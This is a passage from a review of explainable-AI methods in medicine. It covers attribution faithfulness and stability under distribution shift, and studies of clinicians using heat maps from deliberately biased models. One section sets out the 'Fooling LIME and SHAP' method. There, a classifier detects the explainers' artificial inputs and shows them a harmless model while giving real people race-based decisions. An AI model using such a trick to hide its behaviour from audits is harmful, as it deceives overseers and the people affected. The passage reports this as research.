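*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though it requires a lot of computation. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR favours blurry heat maps. ROAR also evaluates a retrained network rather than the one that produced the explanation, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious problem when the original network relies on a spurious feature. If a hospital erased the watermark from every X-ray and retrained, the new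 network might learn to use the lungs instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the watermark as unimportant, even if the original network had used nothing else.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of Hooker's argument. They say that if a given trained network's confidence falls when features are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. They object to unfamiliar inputs because the network never learned how to respond to them, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data.

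One example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The model never saw the mask symbol during this training, so its output for the mask has nothing to do with what it learned about sentiment.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text with most of the words removed and the label unchanged. Average accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. Many faithfulness scores also fell. For example, when the researchers picked the best of many random selections of words, comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower than with standard training. They attribute the higher scores under standard training to unfamiliar inputs, on which it is easier to find words whose removal sends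 the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

The same effect may explain the rising scores on film reviews. A film review with missing words is unfamiliar in two ways to a model trained on complete restaurant reviews, so the model's confidence may change more no matter which words are missing. If so, training on incomplete restaurant reviews would remove only part of the problem. The new hospital would face the same limit, because training the network on partly covered X-rays from the source hospital wouldn't make the new hospital's own X-rays familiar to it.

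Tests of image attributions can give contradictory results under shift. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) measured how the probability of the predicted class changed as they added or removed the parts of a photograph ranked most important. The average probability should be high as parts are added (insertion) and low as they are removed (deletion). When a bird classifier moved from its own dataset to another set of North American birds, insertion for a common attribution method fell from 0.68 to 0.37, which suggests a worse explanation, but deletion also fell, from 0.065 to 0.034, which suggests a better one.

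Both scores shrank by nearly the same factor, to 54% and 53% of their original values, as would happen if the classifier had only become less confident and the explanations were as good as before. On distorted photographs of the original birds, however, insertion fell to 21% of its original value and deletion to 38%, so a uniform drop in confidence can't explain the whole change. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the attributions themselves got worse, and their examples show selected regions that include irrelevant background.

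### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP generate their explanations from altered inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how, for a table of patient or customer records, LIME changes each feature independently and the usual version of SHAP combines values from different records. Both methods can produce combinations that never occur, such as a ten-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

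Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose f is a classifier that decides purely by race, and ψ is a harmless classifier that uses an irrelevant feature. The developer trains a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP creates, then deploys the combination

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

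Real people get the racist decision. The explanation method mostly queries artificial records, so it mostly describes ψ.

The researchers tried this on three datasets, covering criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. For the loan applicants, the hidden feature was gender. When ψ used one feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test record in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for the irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42.

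SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The sensitive feature dropped from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of the defendants' records, all of the community records and 85% of the loan records. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also changed some real decisions, agreeing with the original biased classifier on 75 to 91% of test records, while those built to fool LIME agreed on all of them.

The experiment also shows how little LIME and SHAP can reveal about a classifier that treats artificial inputs differently from real ones. Even if a hospital trusts its supplier not to sabotage the classifier, this could happen by accident, because ordinary training gives a network no reason to treat the two alike. Gradient methods don't create artificial inputs, but Slack and colleagues cite other researchers who changed the heat maps these methods produce at will, by altering images too slightly for people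 to see.

### Stability

An attribution is unstable if it changes a lot when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as a little noise in the image. This is a different fault from unfaithfulness. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that slight noise reordered pixel importance almost arbitrarily in three gradient methods. A fixed picture that didn't depend on the network was perfectly stable, although it explained nothing.

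*CAMEO* (2026) reports how imperceptible noise changed Grad-CAM maps for 3,000 photographs of skin conditions. Structural similarity between the maps with and without noise averaged 0.758, where 1 means identical, and was below 0.7 for a quarter of the photographs. These were training images, so the maps can be unstable even without a distribution shift.

Attributions can also differ between runs on the same image and network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that common versions of SHAP use random samples, so a second run can give different attributions for the same prediction.

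Retraining has a larger effect on attributions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in random factors such as their starting weights or the order of the training data. Networks with similar accuracy could give the same prediction with different attributions. Part of this difference may be correct, since networks that use different features should have different attributions.

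Correlated features make this more likely, since one network can use a feature where another uses its near-duplicate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its test, which retrained a model 50 times on the same data, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), the two blood pressure readings were the most important predictors in one model trained on the Framingham heart data but ranked last in some others.

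Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared chest X-ray heat maps from before and after fine-tuning. They used 2,430 images that all three of their networks had classified correctly both times. The table shows how much the highlighted areas overlap, calculated as the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights.

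| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network according to one method but not the other. For its COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. Some of the change in the heat maps may reflect real changes in the networks, because fine-tuning also made them more accurate overall. But a doctor who compared heat maps before and after a software update could draw opposite conclusions depending on the method.

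*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about new hospitals. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to unlabelled images from the place where it is used. The researchers tested 16 adaptation methods and a control without adaptation in 2,958 runs on tissue slides, and compared the heat maps for the same slides before and after. Their stability index averages six measures of agreement and equals 1 if nothing changes.

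| Adaptation method | Heat map stability | Change in AUC | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |
| LAME | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| CoTTA | 0.900 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| BN-Adapt | 0.786 | −0.016 | +0.010 |

The heat maps moved with CoTTA although the network's performance barely changed, but they stayed the same with T3A while both ranking and calibration got much worse. T3A changes only the last step, which turns the network's internal representation into a label, and the heat maps don't reflect that change. Bahumanya and colleagues counted 54 runs in which the AUC was steady but the ECE rose by more than 0.05, and 51 of them used LAME or T3A. A hospital that monitored its heat maps would have missed these failures.

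### Which failures hide a spurious feature and which invent one

How an unfamiliar input affects an attribution depends on how the network responds to that input. Suppose a network assigns a 0.90 probability of pneumonia to an X-ray with a watermark, and would assign 0.30 if the watermark had never been there. LIME covers the watermark with a grey patch. If the network responds to the patch much as it did to the watermark, the probability might fall only to 0.85. LIME would then give the watermark a contribution of about 0.05 instead of 0.60, and the heat map would hide the network's reliance on it.

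The opposite error is also possible. Another network might ignore the watermark and give a probability of 0.90 with or without it. If the grey patch itself disrupts the prediction and lowers the probability to 0.50, the watermark would seem to have contributed 0.40, and the doctor would wrongly think the network had relied on a spurious feature.

Other failures mostly hide spurious features. Deliberate manipulation is designed to hide them, and redundancy can hide them too. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, many regions each revealed which hospital the image came from, so covering any one of them would have left the network plenty of other clues. Each region could then get a low attribution even if the network relied entirely on identifying the hospital.

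An attribution no better than random can miss a feature that the network relies on or highlight one that it ignores, but the two errors are not equally likely. If a heat map highlights three of 20 patches at random, it has an 85% chance of missing a watermark that the network relies on and a 15% chance of highlighting one that the network ignores. Instability can also cause either error by moving a highlight away from the watermark or onto it.

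Repeating the explanation with slightly different noise helps identify accidental highlights, because they tend to move between repeats. It doesn't help if the network responds to every grey patch as it does to the watermark, because every repeat will contain the same error. Replacing a suspected watermark with ordinary background is a better check, because the edited X-ray looks like a real one.

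## Clinicians shown biased diagnostic models

A heat map that faithfully highlights an irrelevant feature helps only if the clinician acts on what it shows. In a randomized study in *JAMA* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians do. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them some predictions from models that relied on the wrong features.

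Each clinician worked through nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were among the causes. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed the first two patients without a model, the next six with one, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Of the six vignettes with a model, three used standard predictions and three used biased ones, and the clinicians did not know which were which.

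The trial registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three biases. One model always gave a high score for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and a third did so for COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician was shown only one of these biases and saw standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

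All the clinicians saw the model's scores, from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to also see a Grad-CAM heat map whenever a score was above 50, while the other 231 saw only the scores. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the value of the explanations, which the wolf and husky experiment could not do.

The heat maps showed the models' biases. The researchers had actually trained the "pneumonia" model to predict age, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of its heat maps, which highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained that the heat map for heart failure highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered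 these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

### Accuracy with and without heat maps

The table combines the accuracies in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* with the percentage-point changes from baseline that the researchers reported.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
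| No model | 73.0% | – | – |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, scores and heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, scores and heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). If the heat maps had led clinicians to ignore the biased models altogether, accuracy would have returned to about 73% and the explanation value would have been 11.3 points, about five times the improvement observed.

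The researchers concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval is wide enough to include a useful partial benefit or a small additional loss. But accuracy with the heat maps was clearly below the baseline, so the heat maps did not come close to solving the problem.

The biased models caused harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients did not have. These errors should have been a favourable test for heat maps, because a heat map could highlight the misleading feature in the image. If a model had missed a disease, its score would have been below 50 and no heat map would have appeared.

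### From heat map to decision

To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, recognise that the highlighted region was irrelevant, and disregard the score. The study did not measure these steps separately, so it can't show at which step most clinicians went wrong.

Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A clinician who thinks the coloured area marks the disease, rather than the evidence behind the score, may look for pneumonia there instead of questioning the model. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* describes a survey of 206 clinicians in which heat maps were the most popular of three formats but the least well understood. Clinicians answered 76% of the comprehension questions about heat maps correctly, compared with 90% for bar charts and 92% for force plots, which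 show how each factor raises or lowers a prediction. However, those heat maps displayed measurements from intensive care, and X-ray overlays may be easier or harder to read.

Clinicians need more than knowledge of anatomy to recognise the region as irrelevant. Pneumonia is more common in old age and heart failure is more common in people with obesity, so a clinician who worked out which feature the model was using might have found it reasonable. The fault was that the model gave a high score to every patient over 80, which a single heat map can't show. Two thirds of the participants also did not know that a model could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, so many had no particular reason to look for such a fault.

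A clinician who distrusts the score still has to make the diagnosis, and these were difficult cases. According to an editorial published with the study and quoted by AuntMinnie, time pressure in hospitals would probably make people defer to models even more.

An effect as small as the one observed doesn't require clinicians to have ignored the heat maps, because losses at each step compound. To take invented rates, if 70% of clinicians understand the heat map, 60% of those recognise the region as irrelevant, and half of those disregard the score, only 21% escape the bias. Average accuracy would then rise by 0.21 × 11.3, or about 2.4 points.

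### How a built-in bias differs from distribution shift

The biased models resemble a classifier that has failed at a new hospital, because they gave high scores that had little to do with the disease. But the researchers built the bias in and did not move any model between hospitals. The study therefore tests how clinicians respond to a bad explanation, not how often distribution shift produces one.

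Real heat maps are probably less obvious. In the three-site test by Chapagai and colleagues, one network's heat maps rarely emphasised areas outside the chest.

Other differences could help the doctor at the new hospital do better than the study's participants. Each participant saw only three vignettes with biased predictions, whereas a doctor who used the same model for months might notice a pattern or learn how some patients fared. The hospital could also warn its doctors that the model was new there, but a warning may not be enough. In Adebayo and colleagues' test with dog breeds, a warning did not change the median ratings people gave after seeing heat maps.

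### Radiographers and a network that met a real shift

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), the network failed even though the researchers had not deliberately biased it. They trained it to find abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands from a large public dataset. It did well on test images from the same dataset but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital in Australia.

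Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each received three of the 21 examinations. They first judged the images alone, then with a heat map, and finally with the network's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

| Group and network's diagnosis | Images alone | After heat map | After diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, network right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Qualified, network right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
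| Students, network wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, network wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the network was wrong, both groups became less accurate at each stage, although these declines were not statistically significant. For examinations that contained an abnormality, seeing the heat map significantly lowered accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6%.

The confidence score did not reliably warn of errors either. The network missed one abnormality with 99.3% confidence and correctly identified another with only 83.6%. Explanations are supposed to be most useful in this situation, but the order of the stages limits what the experiment can show about their value. Participants saw the heat map before they knew the network's diagnosis, so at that stage they could not use it to reject a prediction. No group saw the diagnosis and confidence score without the heat map, which would have isolated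 the value of the explanation.

The participants also worked in poor conditions, with 43% of them using mobile phones. Their accuracy on the images alone was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

### Hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them

If heat maps worked perfectly, clinicians would reject exactly the predictions that would mislead them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, approximated this by using the known diagnoses to hide wrong predictions. To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of all hidden predictions. In place of a hidden score, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

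The 259 participants treated patients with the same three conditions as in the *JAMA* study. They began with three cases without a model. For the next six, 125 participants saw every prediction and the other 134 saw only those the researchers had not hidden. The table covers only treatment decisions for which the researchers would hide the model's prediction.

| Setting | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
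|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. The remaining gap in accuracy (55% against 62%) was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the scores still shown may have drawn attention away from the conditions without one.

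The earlier two-model example assumed that a doctor who rejects a prediction is as accurate as one who never had a model. This experiment suggests that the assumption is too optimistic, and that even an explanation that identified nearly every error might not restore all the lost accuracy. Experience with decision support tools may help, since the 78 clinicians who had used them before regained all the accuracy they had lost, while the other 181 regained 3 of 12 points. However, Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

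### Other types of explanation

The *JAMA* researchers thought that images might explain a model poorly and that text might work better, according to Healthcare Dive. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested several formats with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Participants saw a prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation from a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

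Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when a convincing explanation accompanied a wrong diagnosis, lay people's accuracy fell while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students followed wrong advice more readily than experienced physicians did. Physicians also deferred more to the model when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a written explanation. Their steady accuracy means that the explanations did them little harm, but not that they used the explanations to catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

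The format of a written explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without a language model or to see its output in one of three formats: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. The list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

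Explanations have also improved clinical decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, some with explanations and some without. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy patients, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups identified 90.4% of diseased patients, which implies that explanations cut false alarms from about 32% of healthy patients to 23%. The biased models in the *JAMA* study also caused mainly false alarms, but heat maps did not significantly reduce them.

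*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Of 13 clinical studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. The review also cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the model, so explanations can sometimes alert clinicians to a model's mistakes.

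### Physicians trained before the test

The *JAMA* researchers also proposed training as a remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult GPT-4o, a language model, on six invented cases. The trial's researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors inserted on purpose.

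*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model and that those who received flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores. A general course therefore did not protect physicians from plausible errors, but because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The trial also did not test heat maps, so it doesn't show whether practising on heat maps from models with known faults would help clinicians catch more errors.

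## Human decisions on out-of-distribution cases

The clinicians in the *JAMA* study saw models whose bias the researchers had built in. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, changed the cases instead. They gave people a model's help on cases like its training data and on cases unlike them, using three datasets:

- ICPSR holds records of 40,551 US defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again.
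- COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.
- BIOS contains 205,360 online biographies. Participants guessed whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

To create a shift, the researchers trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. They used younger defendants and shorter biographies as out-of-distribution (OOD) cases. They chose the cut-offs that reduced the models' accuracy the most, so the drops are probably larger than an arbitrary split would produce.

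All three models were linear, meaning they add up the features with fixed weights. The explanations showed these weights as colours, so they were faithful by construction.

### Six kinds of help, but none without explanations

Participants studied a few practice examples and then decided 20 cases, ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution. Static help consisted of the predicted label and coloured highlights on the features that counted for or against it. Interactive help also let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

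One group had no help at any stage. Two groups had help only with the practice examples, static for one and interactive for the other. The remaining three had help both with the practice examples and while deciding. One of them had static help throughout, another had interactive help throughout, and the third had interactive help in practice and static help while deciding. Each group had 216 people per dataset, for a total of 3,888 participants.

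No group saw predictions without explanations, and nobody saw a confidence score. If people did better with AI help than without it, the predicted label alone might have been the reason, so the experiment can't measure how much the explanations helped. It can still show how people with both a prediction and an explanation behave on unfamiliar cases, and whether interactive explanations work better than static ones.

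### Why the gap between people and models narrowed

The table compares the models with the participants who had no help.

| Dataset | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, OOD cases | Model, OOD cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, every group, with or without help, was significantly less accurate than the model. On OOD cases, every group was still significantly worse than the model at guessing professions. With young defendants, four of the six ICPSR groups and one of the COMPAS groups were slightly more accurate than the model, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

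The gap between people and the model was smaller on OOD cases in almost every group. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people have more to contribute on these cases. But the gap also narrowed for people without help, who went from 7.5 points behind the ICPSR model on in-distribution cases to 0.9 points ahead on OOD cases, so explanations can't be the main reason.

Part of the narrowing is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is right with probability a on a question with two possible answers, and people give the same answer as the model with probability r, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy is ar + (1 − a)(1 − r), which falls short of the model's by

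(2a − 1)(1 − r)

If r is 0.70, the shortfall is 0.11 when the model is 68.4% accurate and 0.03 when it is 55% accurate. The shortfall shrinks by 0.08 even though people behave the same way in both cases and can't tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

The type of help made no significant difference to accuracy in either defendant dataset. With biographies, help during the decisions improved accuracy on familiar cases and, for the most part, on OOD cases. The BIOS model was much more accurate than people working alone, so following its label more often would have been enough to produce this improvement.

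### Agreement with wrong predictions

A better test of whether people catch errors is how often they agree with the model when it is wrong. In ICPSR, all six groups agreed with wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones, as did three groups in COMPAS. In BIOS, the two rates did not differ significantly in any group that had help.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising a model's mistakes on unfamiliar defendants. However, three of the six groups never saw the predictions for the cases they were deciding, so they "agreed" with the model only when they happened to choose the same answer. Since agreement fell in these groups too, at least part of the fall came from people and the model making different mistakes about young defendants, rather than from people noticing bad predictions.

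Seeing the predictions and explanations instead made people more likely to repeat the model's errors on the cases where it was weakest, young ICPSR defendants and short biographies. On both, all three groups that had help during the decisions agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than the group without any help. No group saw predictions alone, so it is unclear whether the explanations contributed to this.

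In ICPSR, all five groups with some help agreed with correct predictions less often when the defendants were young, even the two groups that never saw the predictions for the cases they were deciding. In BIOS, by contrast, most groups agreed with correct predictions more often when the text was short. Liu and colleagues suspect that people felt less sure of themselves with so little to read and relied more on the model. But people without help were actually more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones.

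In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found that people relied on the model more on OOD cases, even though it performed worse there. At the new hospital, an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner may be harder for both the doctor and the network to read, and a doctor who feels unsure may rely more on the network when it deserves less trust. In ICPSR, by contrast, people who saw the predictions agreed with them less often for young defendants, so a result from one task may not hold for another.

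### Letting people experiment with the model

Interactive explanations should make it easier to find a model's faults. A participant who suspects that the ICPSR model puts too much weight on age can make the defendant ten years older and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers do a similar test when they add or remove a hospital tag.

In both defendant datasets, people with interactive help were more likely to say that the model's assistance had been useful. But they were no more accurate than people with static explanations, and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In ICPSR, the group with interactive help throughout agreed with wrong predictions at the highest rate of all six groups. Interactive groups took a median of about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

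In an exit survey, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own predictions. In ICPSR, those who had used interactive explanations chose age and type of offence more often, and previous convictions less often. In COMPAS, they chose race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues warn that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases, though they note that race was among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in the COMPAS data.

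Age also determined which defendants were out of distribution, so paying attention to it might have helped participants treat those cases with more care, but the accuracy figures give no evidence that it did. To use age this way, participants would have had to know that the model's training data included no young defendants, and they could not have learned this from the model's weights or from seeing how its prediction changed when a defendant's age was changed.

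In a pilot study, 15 people thought aloud while they worked. They tended to reject predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuition, which is one reason why seeing a model's logic may not help. One participant asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release, and thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been right, because people who face severe punishment have more reason to comply.

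In Chen and colleagues' terms, these participants had an intuition about mechanism that may have been wrong. The doctor who sees a highlighted watermark needs only an intuition about relevance, which is much safer. None of the features in the defendant datasets was as plainly irrelevant as a watermark, so the experiment gave people little chance to use the kind of knowledge that makes explanations most promising.

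### A confidence score that worked

Liu and colleagues left out the confidence score, but it guided people in the income experiment of *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Some of the 72 participants read, for example, that the model was right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. The researchers selected cases evenly from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so that low-confidence predictions were as common as high-confidence ones.

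When participants couldn't see the model's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. When they could see the score, they relied on the model more if it was high, even in a version where they had to decide whether to delegate a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

Participants had good reason to trust the confidence score, because Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had checked that the model's probabilities matched the outcomes and had drawn the test cases at random from the same dataset as the training cases. Under distribution shift, new cases no longer come from the same distribution as the training cases.

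The SHAP charts in the second experiment did not guide people in this way, although in principle they contained the same information as the score. When the model's confidence was low, the bars for a high income and the bars for a low income had nearly equal total lengths, so participants could have estimated its confidence by comparing the two totals. The researchers suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looked sensible whether the model's confidence was high or low.

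This small test suggests that an explanation is a poor substitute for a working confidence score. It provides little evidence about what an explanation adds when the score fails, because no participant saw both.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Other researchers have deliberately shown people misleading confidence scores. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The model was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average confidence differed between groups.

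| Average confidence shown | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When confidence scores were inflated by 10 points, people lost about 40% of the benefit, mainly because they followed more wrong suggestions. Only 26% of those who saw the inflated scores recognised them as too high. Measured calibration errors under distribution shift are often much larger than 10 points.

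In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the scores were too high or too low, and gave them feedback on practice photographs. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions. But they also trusted the predictions less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more correct ones. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A hospital that only warned its doctors about inflated scores could get the same result, since a general warning doesn't tell them which predictions to reject.

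In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which people performed worst with models that combined low accuracy with high confidence. Their own experiment instead used a model whose confidence was low on every label it got wrong. The 130 participants checked the model's labels for pictures of cats and dogs in sets of 15, with 18 seconds per set. Five labels in each set were wrong, and a yellow border marked them as low-confidence.

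Half of the participants saw mislabelled pictures of cats and dogs, while the rest saw mislabelled pictures of squirrels and other small mammals that the model had not learned to classify. The second group said they understood better how the model worked and reacted faster, but they corrected fewer errors. People may not make full use of a score even if it detects unfamiliar inputs.

### Telling people which cases are unfamiliar

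Liu and colleagues propose showing people how similar a case is to the training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* tests a simple version of this idea with numerical predictions. People should adjust a model's prediction more when a case lies outside its training data, but participants who saw cases both inside and outside the training data adjusted the predictions for the two kinds by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

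A warning that a case had unusual feature values reduced this distance by an average of 35%. A message confirming that the values were normal reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. These messages describe the input rather than the model's reasoning, so they could help when a heat map looks normal, but they would not help with a watermark that also appears in the training data.

### The wider record of explanations

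*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Showing people an explanation or the model's confidence made no significant difference to this second comparison.

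The comparison between studies with and without explanations is less reliable than a randomised experiment, because the studies also differ in their tasks, models and participants. It also uses the same demanding standard as Fok and Weld's review, and an explanation can improve decisions without meeting that standard.

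## Predicting model errors in new domains from explanations

People gained little from explanations in most of these experiments, but the explanations may still have contained information they failed to use. A program can add up attributions exactly and learn from examples which patterns go with errors. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained such a program to predict when a question-answering model would be wrong on unfamiliar texts.

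The model was RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a phrase in its passage, which the model has to find. Ye and Durrett then tried the model on three other sets:

- SQuAD-Adv contains SQuAD questions with a distracting sentence at the end of each passage. The sentence resembles the question but contains a wrong answer.
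- TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with snippets from the web.
- HotpotQA also uses Wikipedia, but many of its questions require several steps of reasoning.

The F1 score of an answer measures how many words it shares with the correct one, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit. The model's average F1 score was 92.2 on SQuAD but only 68.0 on SQuAD-Adv, 62.1 on TriviaQA and 66.3 on HotpotQA.

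### From word attributions to a predicted error

Ye and Durrett assumed that the user can send the model inputs and read its probabilities but can't look inside it or retrain it. They therefore used LIME and SHAP, which need only the model's outputs. For each question, they ran the model on 2,048 copies with different words masked and calculated an attribution φᵢ for each word i. They then added up the attributions by type of word:

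F(v) = Σ φᵢ, over all words i of type v

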